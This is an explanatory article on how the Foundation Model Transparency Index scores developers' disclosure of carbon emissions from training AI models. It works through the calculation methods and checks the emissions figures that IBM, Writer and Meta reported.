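# Carbon emissions disclosure for foundation model training in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

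## What the index asks and what earns the point

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the companies that build large AI models tell the public about those models. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models run it with colleagues at other universities and have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. In each edition, they score every developer on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and each yes earns one point. One question, the carbon indicator, is whether the developer discloses the carbon emitted in building its model.

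A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2, is an AI model that is trained on a very broad body of data and can be adapted to many uses. Most developers have several, but the index scores each developer only on its flagship model. In the first edition, the researchers chose the flagship based on prominence and capability. Since 2024, companies that submit their own reports have had a say in the choice, with guidance to weigh the resources spent, the model's capabilities and its effect on society. The carbon indicator therefore doesn't cover emissions from training a company's other models.

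In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) modelled their index on social science scorecards such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines many measurements into one number per country. They wanted to record what developers disclose, and hoped that ranking competitors would push them to disclose more. They suspected that some companies disclosed nothing on a topic only because nobody there had considered whether to publish.

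### The quantities involved

A developer runs many experiments to choose the data and settings before the final training run, which produces the model it releases. All of this work uses electricity, some of it from power plants that burn coal or gas. The resulting emissions are usually measured in metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent (tCO2eq), a unit that counts methane and other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

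The link between electricity and emissions is the carbon intensity of the supply: the kilograms of CO2eq emitted per kilowatt-hour. It is low where hydropower or nuclear plants dominate and high where coal does. IBM, in its answer to the 2025 edition, took the US national average of 0.39 kg per kilowatt-hour and multiplied it by an estimated 757 megawatt-hours of training energy, which gives 295.2 tCO2eq. (A kilogram per kilowatt-hour is the same as a ton per megawatt-hour, so the multiplication needs no conversion.)

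### The wording of 2023 and 2024

In the first edition, the carbon indicator was number 25, one of seven indicators in a group called Compute. The other six covered the amount of computation, development time, the hardware, its owner, energy use and any broader environmental impact. The carbon indicator covered emissions "associated with the energy used" in building the model. That wording excludes embodied emissions, which come from manufacturing the chips and servers.

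Under the indicator's notes, a developer earned the point by reporting emissions in suitable units, normally tons of CO2, to at least one significant figure, such as 500 tCO2. The developer did not have to break the figure down by phase of development, but had to make clear whether it covered a single run or also included repeated runs, the search for good training settings, or the training of auxiliary models. Two developers could therefore earn the same point with figures that measured quite different things, provided each made its scope clear. The notes did not require developers to explain how they arrived at the number.

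To justify the question, Bommasani and colleagues cited Lacoste and colleagues (2019) and Patterson and colleagues (2021), two studies of how to estimate the emissions of machine learning. They cited Strubell and colleagues (2019) and Luccioni and Hernández-García (2023) under the next indicator, on broader environmental impact, which covered topics such as cooling water and the metals in specialized hardware. That indicator was much easier to satisfy, because any meaningful discussion earned the point, even an incomplete one.

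The second edition kept all 100 questions and their thresholds but changed where the evidence came from. For the first edition, the researchers searched the public record themselves. For the second, described in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), they asked 19 developers to submit reports that answered each question directly, and 14 did. They made the change because a search might miss something, a direct answer leaves less room for interpretation than a passage in a technical paper that only touches on the question, and searching took a great deal of work. Because the team publishes the reports, a company could also get credit for a number it had never published before. Some of the emissions figures in the 2024 edition first became public this way.

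### What changed in 2025

The team rewrote most of the index for the third edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only 9 stayed the same. The Compute group grew to nine questions. The carbon indicator remained, with several changes, as number 27.

The indicator is now named "Carbon emissions for final training run", but its question is still about carbon emitted "in building the model", and its notes still allow a figure that includes additional runs and tuning if the developer makes that clear. A developer can reasonably read the indicator as covering only the final run or as covering other runs too, and the choice matters a good deal. IBM estimated that developing its whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took about nine times as much computation as the final run of the one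 8-billion-parameter model whose emissions it reported. The 2025 edition has separate questions for the computation used in the final run and the total including experiments, but only one question each for energy and carbon.

The developer must now also describe its method, which may be an estimate. This is probably the most useful of the changes, because outsiders can't check a tonnage on its own. If the developer discloses the energy used, the carbon intensity and the arithmetic, a reader can repeat the calculation and dispute the inputs.

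The emissions must also correspond to the energy that the developer reports under the preceding indicator. The question no longer includes the phrase about "the energy used", but this requirement has much the same effect, and embodied emissions are still excluded. Water, which in 2023 was one example under broader environmental impact, now has its own indicator, which also requires a number and a method. The index no longer includes the broader question, which was the only place in the Compute group where a developer could earn credit for discussing the materials in its hardware.

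### A point without a number

The most debatable provision in the 2025 notes covers a developer that cannot measure or estimate its emissions because another party holds the information. The developer can still earn the point by stating what information it lacks and why.

Many developers rent their computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company knows how much electricity the building used. Wan and colleagues write that earlier editions in effect asked these developers for data they would first have to get from someone else. Partly after talking with companies, the team decided to award the point to a developer that admits the gap and names the party it depends on. They generally also award it when a contract forbids disclosure, if the developer is clear about the obligation. This approach has some merit, because an outsider who learns that a particular cloud provider withholds energy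 data knows where to apply pressure.

The objection to the 2025 rule is that a developer can earn the carbon point without disclosing a carbon figure. The number of points may therefore overstate how many companies published their emissions, and readers would have to open each report to find out. In the index's first edition, in 2023, Bommasani and colleagues warned that developers might game the index by declaring that they do not share certain information and giving a justification. The 2025 rule is narrower than what they feared, since it excuses a developer that cannot produce a figure but not one that would rather keep it private.

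How narrow the exception is depends on how strictly the scorers read "unable to measure or estimate". On a strict reading, few developers should qualify, because a company that knows how much computation it used, or how many hours of chip time it paid for, can make a rough estimate from public averages. Mentioning the cloud provider does not seem to be enough by itself. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, answered in 2025 that its computing providers had sustainability and carbon-offset programs, but Wan and colleagues list it among the companies that disclosed none of the key environmental information.

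### The sample answer

The 2025 edition was the first to give companies a sample answer for every indicator. The samples matter more than one might expect, because companies copy them: Wan and colleagues observe that almost every answer from IBM follows their format. For energy and carbon, the samples describe an imaginary model trained with 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic. The energy estimate rests on a conversion factor of 3.74 × 10^21 operations per megawatt-hour, based on information about Nvidia's A100 chip. The carbon estimate then uses a 2023 figure for the carbon intensity of US data centers, 0.375 tons per megawatt-hour. Worked through in full:

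- Energy: 5 × 10^25 ÷ 3.74 × 10^21 ≈ 13,369 MWh
- Emissions: 13,369 MWh × 0.375 tCO2 per MWh ≈ 5,013 tCO2

The sample energy answer describes the first step as multiplying by the factor, but this step should divide by it, because operations divided by operations per megawatt-hour gives megawatt-hours.

Rounding causes a second problem. Both sample answers give the energy as 1 × 10^4 MWh, which is 13,369 MWh rounded to one significant figure. The carbon answer then gives 5 × 10^3 tCO2, described as the printed energy multiplied by 0.375. But 10,000 × 0.375 is 3,750, which rounds to 4 × 10^3. The printed carbon figure is right only if one starts from the unrounded energy. The example is invented, but it shows how coarse the required precision is. A developer can follow the template exactly and publish an energy figure a quarter below its own estimate, and a reader who checks the carbon against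 that figure will get a different answer.

The choice of method can change the result far more than rounding does. IBM calculated energy use from the hours its chips had run, their power draw and an allowance for the data center's overhead, rather than from the sample's conversion factor. Its figures imply about 7.5 × 10^20 operations per megawatt-hour, a fifth of the sample's factor. If IBM had divided its 5.66 × 10^23 operations by the sample's factor, it would have arrived at about 151 MWh and 59 tons, instead of 757 MWh and 295 tons. A likely reason for the gap is that a factor taken from a chip's specifications assumes a speed that real training does not reach. Either answer states a method and matches its energy figure, so either would meet the written criteria.

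### Why high emissions can score

A developer earns the point by disclosing its emissions, however large they are, so one that reports half a million tons scores higher on this indicator than one that emitted fifty tons without reporting it. Bommasani and colleagues give a similar example for the wages indicator, where a company that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would score and one that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not.

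The Foundation Model Transparency Index accepts that rewarding disclosure could encourage companies to publish for show without changing anything. It argues that outsiders need to know what a developer does before they can judge whether it behaves responsibly, and that transparency should be only one factor in that judgment. It tells policymakers plainly that disclosure may not cut emissions.

Yes-or-no scoring has a similar drawback, which the authors also acknowledge. It makes scoring simpler and less subjective, but a developer that barely meets the threshold gets the same point as one that documents everything, and partial disclosure below the threshold earns zero, just as no disclosure does.

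### Scorers and appeals

Two members of the team score every answer independently and then settle disagreements by discussion. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores in 2023, 85.3% of the 1,400 in 2024 and 89.4% of the 1,300 in 2025. These rates measure how consistently two people apply the criteria to the same text. They are not evidence that the emissions figures are accurate, because the scorers do not audit them. The scorers justified IBM's carbon point with only the words "295.2 tCO2eq with clear estimation methodology".

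In 2025 the team contacted 23 companies, and only seven submitted reports. The team wrote reports for six more from public material, using an AI agent to help with the search. The seven companies could release new emissions figures in their reports, but for the other six the team could find only figures that were already public.

Every company can contest its scores before publication. In 2023, companies had two weeks to object and could cite only information already public on September 15 of that year. Eight of the ten objected, and their scores rose by an average of 1.25 points. From 2024, companies discussed their scores over several weeks of emails and video meetings, and could add new information. In 2025, they clarified, corrected or expanded their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points between the first draft and the final version.

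## How a training emissions figure is calculated

Most published figures come from two multiplications. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, set them out in essentially this form:

- Energy (kWh) = GPU-hours × average power per GPU (kW) × PUE
- Emissions (kg CO2eq) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2eq per kWh)

A GPU-hour is one hour of running one graphics processor (GPU), the chip that most developers train on. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.10, cooling and power delivery add 10% to the computers' energy use.

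For OpenAI's GPT-3, Patterson and colleagues assumed 10,000 GPUs running for 14.8 days, or about 3.55 million GPU-hours. Using OpenAI's figures of 330 watts per GPU and a PUE of 1.10, they calculated that training used 1,287 megawatt-hours. They defaulted to the US average carbon intensity of 0.429 kg per kWh, which gave 552 tons. The 552-ton figure, which later papers often repeat, doesn't reflect the grid where OpenAI trained the model.

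### Who knows each number

Developers can read GPU-hours from their own logs. Outsiders can estimate them from the total amount of computation, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) does for models on the sharing site Hugging Face, but they also need to know how fast the chips worked. OpenAI's chips averaged 24.6 trillion operations per second each on GPT-3, against a theoretical peak of 125 trillion. Assuming the peak would have given a fifth of the actual GPU-hours, and so a fifth of the emissions.

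Many developers estimate power draw using the chip's thermal design power, a ceiling that the manufacturer publishes. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) logged the actual power draw at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that builds open models. The GPUs had a ceiling of 700 watts each, and drew over 600 while training and just over 100 while saving a copy of the model. When there are no measurements, Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, assume 60–80% of the ceiling.

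A chip's power ceiling somewhat overstates what the chip draws, but it leaves out the rest of the server. Patterson and colleagues included memory, fans and the host processor, and their figure for GPT-3 was 330 watts per chip, above the chip's 300-watt ceiling. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) multiply measured GPU power by 1.74 to cover this equipment before applying PUE. If that factor is right, a developer that multiplies the ceiling only by PUE will get a figure about a third too low.

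Power usage effectiveness (PUE) comes from the data center's operator. Google publishes it for each site, and a developer that can't get the figure for its data center can use an average. The US average in 2020 was 1.59, while Google's Iowa data center had a PUE of 1.11, so using the average for that site would overstate emissions by a factor of about 1.4.

Carbon intensity matters most. Utilities and governments publish it, so a developer that knows where it trained can usually look it up. Typical values are 0.1 to 0.6 kg per kWh, though some grids are lower. Patterson and colleagues found that it varied by a factor of five to ten even within the same country and company. In *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) presented an online calculator that uses the hardware, training time and location to estimate emissions. Patterson and colleagues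 found that its estimates ranged from about half to 1.6 times their own figures.

These uncertainties compound each other. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.79 million GPU-hours, but it published no power measurements. Raza and colleagues estimated the training emissions at 301 to 984 tons by varying the other three inputs within plausible limits.

### The estimate that everyone misread

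Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, brought this kind of calculation to language models. They ran several published models for up to a day each and sampled the power drawn by the GPUs, processors and memory. They then multiplied the measured power by the training times the developers had reported and by a PUE of 1.58, the 2018 global average. They converted energy into emissions using the US average of 0.954 pounds (about 0.43 kg) of CO2 per kWh.

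By this method, an ordinary training run of a translation model called Transformer (big) emitted 192 pounds. The same table also covered a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of candidate designs, that Google researchers had run to improve on the Transformer. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons), about five times their figure for a car over its lifetime, including fuel.

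The popular press reported the search's emissions as those of training a single model. The search produced more than 3,000 times the emissions of an ordinary training run, and a developer does not repeat it for every model. The layout probably contributed to the confusion, because both figures appeared under the heading "Training one model".

The estimate was also too high for the search itself. Patterson and colleagues, who included everyone who had run the search, recalculated it from Google's records. To save time, the search had tested its candidates on a small stand-in task, with a smaller model and smaller batches of data. The smaller model cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and the smaller batches cut it by another factor of 8. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full size throughout. Correcting this alone lowers the estimate from 284 tons to 15.2.

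Google had also run the search on its own chips, in a data center with a PUE of 1.10. The chips did about 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as the GPUs in the estimate. Accounting for both the chips and the data center brings the figure to 3.2 tons, 1/88 of the original estimate. Strubell and colleagues had set out to estimate the search on ordinary GPUs in an average US data center, so their error was the factor of 18.7 from the stand-in task, not the difference in hardware and data center.

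Google had an obvious interest in the smaller number. In the paper's calculation, 200 chips × 6.8 days × 24 hours × 208 watts × 1.10 gives about 7,470 kWh, or 3.2 tons at 0.431 kg per kWh. Readers can repeat this arithmetic but can't check the inputs, which came from Google. Patterson and colleagues conceded that the description of the search was scattered over several subsections of the original paper, and that an outsider could easily miss the stand-in task. They concluded that developers should publish energy and emissions themselves. In a follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) wrote that estimates for papers without emissions figures had been off by 100 to 100,000 times. The top of that range seems reachable only by counting the press's misreading as well as the original error.

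### BLOOM, step by step

The fullest worked example is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Over a thousand researchers built it in a year-long project called BigScience and trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, began with the electricity of the GPUs:

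- Energy: 1,082,990 GPU-hours × 0.4 kW = 433,196 kWh
- Emissions: 433,196 kWh × 0.057 kg per kWh ≈ 24.7 tons

The 0.4 kW figure is the chip's maximum power draw. Power use could not be tracked throughout the run, but the GPUs had been observed working at close to full capacity.

For this calculation, Luccioni and colleagues measured the cluster's power draw in three states instead of using PUE. They thought PUE missed too much, since it counts the electricity of a server that is on but doing nothing as computer use, not as overhead. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Switching the servers on without giving them work added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW. They attributed the first 91 kW to BLOOM as idle consumption, which came to 256,646 kWh and 14.6 tons. Applying the site's PUE of 1.2 would have added only about 5 tons.

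This step probably counts some electricity twice. The measured total of 200 kW over the 118 days of training gives about 568 MWh, but the study's two energy figures add up to 690 MWh, likely because a GPU's maximum power already includes the power it draws when idle. Using the measured total throughout would put emissions from electricity at about 32 tons instead of 39.

Embodied emissions, those from manufacturing the hardware, add 11.2 tons to BLOOM's total. Nvidia did not disclose the footprint of its GPUs, so Luccioni and colleagues used an outside estimate of at least 150 kg per GPU, and 2,500 kg for a comparable server. They spread both over six years of use and assigned BLOOM a share based on the hours it used. Morrison and colleagues' 2025 study assumed a four-year lifetime but used the same manufacturing figures, so the two studies' estimates of embodied emissions are not independent.

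Together, these bring BLOOM's total to 50.5 tons. The table shows emissions for the same run on the French grid and on an average US grid, the latter recalculated with the 0.429 kg per kWh that Patterson and colleagues used.

| What the figure covers | French grid (tons) | US average grid (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU electricity only | 24.7 | 186 |
| With idle consumption | 39.3 | 296 |
| With idle consumption and embodied emissions | 50.5 | 307 |

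Embodied emissions are 22% of the French total but under 4% of the American one, so leaving them out understates the total by a larger share for developers on clean grids.

Differences in the carbon intensity of electricity also complicate comparisons between models. BLOOM used a third more electricity than OPT, a Meta model of the same size (433 MWh against 324), yet emitted about 25 tons to OPT's 70. In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta applied one US average, 0.385 kg per kWh, to its own models and to BLOOM and OPT. At that rate, BLOOM's 433 MWh would be 167 tons. This is a fair way to compare how much electricity the models needed, but it does not measure what training BLOOM actually emitted.

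Other papers give different totals for BLOOM. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, gives 81 tons, mainly because it attributes 45 tons to idle equipment instead of 14.6. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gives 220 tons because it assumes the wrong location and electricity mix, although the correct ones were public by then. Most of that study's other estimates were close to published figures.

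*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a newer study of the same supercomputer, also includes the manufacture of the storage, power and cooling equipment, most of which Luccioni and colleagues left out for lack of data. It estimates 21.1 tons for Lucie 7B, a much smaller model, over 574,564 GPU-hours.

### Clean power that a company buys

BLOOM's 0.057 is location-based, so it reflects the mix of power plants on the local grid. A company can also report market-based emissions, which give it credit for clean power it has bought. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate carbon accounting, allows both. Its market-based rules are loose about where and when the clean power is generated. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, a company that uses a megawatt-hour in Georgia in July can offset it with a certificate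 for a clean megawatt-hour generated in Montana in November.

Google also calculated emissions using a stricter method, which credits only clean power bought on the same local grid for the same hour. For its Iowa data center in December 2020, this credit reduced the carbon intensity from 0.478 to 0.080 kg per kWh. It reduced the emissions figure for one small training run there, of the Transformer (big) model on Google's chips, from 18.9 kg to 3.2 kg. Under conventional annual accounting, Google could report zero emissions for the run because it bought enough renewable energy each year to match all the energy it used.

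The argument for crediting renewable energy purchases is that long contracts help finance new wind and solar farms. The credit is meaningful only if the farm would not have been built otherwise, which readers can't tell from an emissions figure. The location-based figure seems better for comparing training runs because it doesn't depend on these purchases.

Developers don't always label location-based and market-based figures correctly. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) calculates 57 kWh for a short additional training run (8 GPUs × 0.7 kW × 9.25 hours × a PUE of 1.1). It reports "location-based" emissions of effectively zero on the grounds that the data center runs on renewable electricity. That is a market-based claim unless the site has its own renewable supply. On an average US grid, the emissions from 57 kWh would be about 24 kg.

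### The final run or all of development

An emissions figure can cover only the final training run or also include some or all of the work before it. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of one of their own projects and found 4,789 training jobs over about six months, totaling 27 years of GPU time. They estimated that training the model once emitted 39 pounds and that the whole project emitted 78,468. For BLOOM, the final run accounted for 37% of the GPU electricity that BigScience used on the supercomputer. Most of the rest went into smaller models, including one with 104 billion parameters.

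The best data come from the Allen Institute. In their 2025 study, Morrison and colleagues counted 493 tons for a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters: 312 for the final runs, 159 for development and 22 for manufacturing the hardware. Development, which includes failed runs, came to half as much as the final runs, or 41% of all GPU-hours. (The 2026 paper gives the earlier share as about 50% of total compute, which overstates it.)

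The 2026 study covers Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%. The emissions were:

| Part of the work | Tons of CO2eq |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 |
| Development | 2,757 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 675 |
| Embodied emissions of the hardware | 172 |
| Total | about 4,251 |

Morrison and colleagues attribute the larger share to the number of stages in modern training. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers now train it in several more rounds to make it follow instructions or reason at length, and each round needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining and over 91% in each of the later rounds. The final training runs in these later rounds can also use a lot of energy. Later training of the 32-billion-parameter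 reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as it did for the model's ordinary counterpart, mostly because the model had to generate billions of words of reasoning to learn from.

The newer total is more than eight times the 2025 total, but the two studies used different methods. The 2025 study measured only GPU power, while the newer one applied a factor of 1.74 to account for the rest of the server. Without that factor, the increase is about fivefold. The figure of 675 tons for synthetic data is also rough, because it matches the published GPU-hours only if one applies the overhead and carbon intensity of the institute's Texas cluster to Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee.

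Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate for larger companies by Denain and Wu of the research group Epoch AI. Based on financial disclosures, it puts final runs at only 10–23% of research computing budgets at three major AI companies. That leaves 77–90% for everything else, a range that includes the 82%. Spending is not the same as emissions, and a company's research budget also pays for work that never leads to a model. Still, the final run is the smaller part under both methods, which are very different.

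The choice of boundary can easily affect the figure more than errors in power or PUE. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a developer could accurately report 536 tons for its own final training, 647 tons for the family's final runs, or 4,251 tons for everything. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to publish at least a multiplier, such as "development cost was N times the final run".

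### Models built on other models

After a developer releases a model openly, other people may train it further on their own data, compress it or merge it with another model, and each derived model takes some energy to make. Raza and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that the open-source community track this footprint across whole families of models. Under their scheme, Data and Impact Accounting, whoever publishes a model would record the hardware, GPU-hours, carbon intensity or region, water use and estimation method. They would also name the model they started from and report only the computation they added, to avoid counting the original training twice. Sites such as Hugging Face would add up the results.

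Raza and colleagues respond to the objection that reporting under the scheme would burden small developers by saying that it is voluntary and that rough estimates are enough. They accept that people may understate their emissions, but argue that readers can do a basic check using the hardware and training time.

The evidence that derived models matter much is weak. Meta's Llama 3 has 146 documented derivatives, each trained for 1 to 500 GPU-hours. Together they used at most 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the 7.7 million used for the original training. The estimate that they add up to between half and three times the original therefore can't be right. It would take 15,400 derivatives at the top of the range to match the original. That many undocumented ones may well exist, but their publishers rarely report the data needed to check. Raza and colleagues examined five derived models on Hugging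 Face, and none disclosed its GPU-hours, energy or emissions.

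## Who disclosed, and whether the figures hold up

Three of the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition earned the carbon point. IBM reported 295.2 tCO2eq, Meta 1,999, and Writer, a US company that sells language models to businesses, 55. IBM and Writer also earned the points for energy and water, but Meta did not. Wan and colleagues report that the other ten companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. These were AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

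All three companies published a figure, so none needed the exception for developers that lack information. The number of carbon points awarded in this edition therefore equals the number of published figures.

### Earlier editions

Wan and colleagues describe all ten companies in the index's first edition, in 2023, as opaque about computational costs. The oddest result that year was that Hugging Face's flagship, BLOOMZ, earned only one of the seven Compute points. BLOOMZ is a further-trained version of BLOOM, which had the most detailed emissions study of any model of its time. BLOOMZ probably scored low because that study covers only BLOOM.

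In 2024, when companies began submitting their own reports, several revealed for the first time how much computation and what hardware they had used. AI21 Labs gave its training computation (6.00 × 10^23 operations), its energy use (570,000 to 760,000 kWh) and its emissions, which Wan and colleagues quote as "2 – 300 tCO2eq". This almost certainly means 200 to 300 tons, because AI21's energy range gives 222 to 296 tons at the US average of 0.39 kg per kWh. The energy range is plausible too, because it works out to 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^21 operations per megawatt-hour, close to the 0.75 × 10^21 calculated from IBM's figures.

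A year later, in its 2025 report, AI21 disclosed none of the three quantities for its new flagship, Jamba 1.6. This is one of the clearest reversals in the index, since the company had already shown it could produce the numbers.

The December 2025 edition is still the latest. The nearest thing to an update is *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), which audited 41 releases of open models against 24 of the 2025 indicators. It did not score carbon disclosure, but it did score some of the information an outsider would need to estimate emissions. Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for computation in the final run, and two met the criterion for training time. Some developers had published GPU-hours or a computing budget without enough explanation to earn the point.

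Islam and Zaman also compared successive releases within ten model families and found ten losses and six gains on the computing indicators. A loss means that the newer model's documents do not meet a criterion that the older model's documents met; the developer did not necessarily withdraw the older documents. One of the losses was for OLMo 3, which did not meet the criterion for final-run computation, although the Allen Institute has published a separate, very detailed study of the OLMo family's emissions.

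### IBM's 295 tons

IBM's arithmetic for Granite 3.0 8B is correct: 832,102 GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × a PUE of 1.3 × 0.39 kg per kWh comes to 295 tons. The GPU-hours look doubtful at first because IBM reports training the model on 768 GPUs over 120 days. If all the GPUs had run throughout, they would have accumulated 2.2 million GPU-hours, and the same method would give 785 tons.

Two other checks support the lower number. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, that is 5.8 × 10^23 operations, close to the 5.66 × 10^23 that IBM calculated by multiplying its GPU-hours by the speed it had measured. At the $2.25 per GPU-hour that IBM assumes, 832,102 GPU-hours cost $1.9 million, close to the $2 million IBM gives for the final pretraining run.

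The GPUs probably spent the equivalent of about 45 of the 120 days on this run. IBM's figure holds up if they were doing other work the rest of the time, but if they were idle, it leaves out the electricity they still used.

A bigger problem is that the figure covers only pretraining, which accounts for $2 million of the $10 million IBM gives as the model's full cost. The rest is $4 million for data processing, $2 million for the search for good training settings, and $2 million for later training and its experiments. IBM projected these costs from GPU-hours, so they can be converted back. At $2.25 per GPU-hour, $10 million buys 4.4 million GPU-hours, which on IBM's other assumptions means about 1,580 tons. The dollar amounts are heavily rounded, but total emissions are clearly several times the reported figure. For the whole Granite 3.0 family, IBM gives 7.7 million GPU-hours, or about 2,730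 tons.

The power estimate is probably low as well, because it counts only the GPUs and the building's overhead. The final run comes to about 440 tons using the Allen Institute's values for the power drawn by the GPUs and the rest of the server, and IBM's PUE.

It's harder to say whether the carbon intensity is too high or too low. IBM trained on its own cluster, Blue Vela, and used a measurement from that data center to estimate water use. For carbon, it used the national average intensity, although the owner of a data center knows which grid supplies it. The 295 tons is therefore an estimate of what the run would have emitted on an average American grid.

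### Writer's 55 tons

Writer calculated its emissions the same way. In its report, published by Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, Writer multiplied 340,000 GPU-hours by 0.4 kW to get about 140 megawatt-hours. It then multiplied that by 0.39 kg per kWh to get 55 tons.

The 0.4 kW is meant to include the data center's overhead, but it is no more than the maximum draw of a single Nvidia A100. One answer in the report describes a mixture of A100s and newer H100s, and another gives 512 H100s. An H100 can draw 0.7 kW. With IBM's power assumptions, which suit H100s, Writer's GPU-hours would give 121 tons.

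The 340,000 GPU-hours are the weakest part. They match the stated training time, since 512 GPUs running for four weeks add up to about 344,000 GPU-hours. But Writer also reports 1.2 × 10^24 operations for the final run, which would require about 980 trillion operations per second from every GPU, compared with the roughly 189 trillion IBM measured on its H100s.

Nvidia lists a theoretical peak of about 989 trillion operations per second for the fastest H100 and 312 trillion for the A100, at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly use for training. Even if all of Writer's GPUs were H100s, they would have had to run at 99% of that peak for four weeks, which no real training run comes close to. At 8-bit precision an H100's peak is twice as high, so they would have run at about half the peak, which is still very fast but not impossible.

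The mismatch could come from an error in either the operation count or the GPU-hours. Writer calculated the operations from the size of the model and its training data, using the same rule of thumb as above, so overstating either would inflate the count. Writer's spending suggests that the GPU-hours are too low, though. It reports spending about $6 million on computing, or nearly $18 for each of the 340,000 GPU-hours, which is eight times the market price that IBM assumed. If Writer's GPUs had worked at IBM's speed, the run would have taken about 1.8 million GPU-hours and cost about $4 million at that price. With IBM's power assumptions, it would have emitted about 630 tons, more than eleven times the published figure.

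Writer states that the 55 tons excludes research and tuning. It reports 3 × 10^25 operations for all of development, 25 times as many as the final run. If emissions scaled with operations, the total would be nearly 1,400 tons. This is hard to reconcile with the only $1.5 million that Writer reports spending on research and development.

### Meta's 1,999 tons, or zero

Meta's figure covers two models in the Llama 4 family. The company's report, also published by Stanford CRFM, gives this breakdown:

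| Model | GPU-hours | Power per GPU | Location-based emissions | Market-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 million | 700 W | 1,354 tons | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 million | 700 W | 645 tons | 0 |
| Total | 7.38 million | | 1,999 tons | 0 |

The market-based figure is zero because Meta says it matches all of its electricity use with clean and renewable energy, so the location-based figure is more useful.

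Unlike Writer's GPU-hours, Meta's pass the test. Scout and Maverick both use 17 billion parameters for each token, and Meta trained them on about 40 trillion and about 22 trillion tokens, respectively. By the rule of thumb, Meta's GPUs each averaged 227 trillion operations per second on Scout and 262 trillion on Maverick, which are ordinary speeds for H100s.

The conversion to emissions is less clear. Dividing the tons by GPU-hours and power gives 0.387 kg per kWh for both models, almost exactly the US average with nothing added for cooling or power delivery. Meta describes the 700 watts as adjusted for the data center's efficiency, but 700 watts is the chip's own maximum. Meta may have left out the overhead and used a national average, or included the overhead and used a cleaner local grid, in which case the two cancel out. It gives neither the overhead nor the carbon intensity, so a reader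 can't tell which. With IBM's PUE and carbon intensity, the total would be about 2,620 tons.

The scorers also applied the energy criterion strictly and the carbon criterion rather loosely. Meta got no point for energy because it reported watts, which measure power, not energy. It still got the carbon point, although that indicator requires a method and a figure that corresponds to the energy reported in the previous answer. The scorers' whole justification is "1999 tCO2eq". Awarding the carbon point was reasonable in substance, since any reader can multiply 7.38 million GPU-hours by 0.7 kW to get 5,166 megawatt-hours.

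A more serious gap is that the emissions table omits a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta credits the quality of Scout and Maverick to distillation from Behemoth, which means it trained them partly to imitate that model. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters per token, 17 times as many as either Scout or Maverick. If Meta had trained it on only as much text as Maverick, at the same speed, the training would have emitted about 11,000 tons. The real amount could be quite different, but it is unlikely to be small compared with the reported 1,999 tons.

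Side by side, the three disclosures look like this. The fifth column applies IBM's power, PUE and carbon intensity to each company's GPU-hours.

| Company | GPU-hours | Reported tons | Reported kg per GPU-hour | Tons on IBM's assumptions | Implied operations per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 832,102 | 295 | 0.35 | 295 | 189 trillion |
| Writer | 340,000 | 55 | 0.16 | 121 | 980 trillion |
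| Meta | 7.38 million | 1,999 | 0.27 | 2,619 | 238 trillion |

An outside reader might reasonably be wary of ranking the companies by these numbers, because the assumptions alone change the emissions per GPU-hour by more than a factor of two.

### Mistral and the choice of flagship

The French developer Mistral published a life-cycle study of its Large 2 model in 2025. The study gives 20,400 tCO2eq for training and use combined. Mistral still earned no points for the resources used to build its model, because the index scored a different model, Mistral Medium 3.

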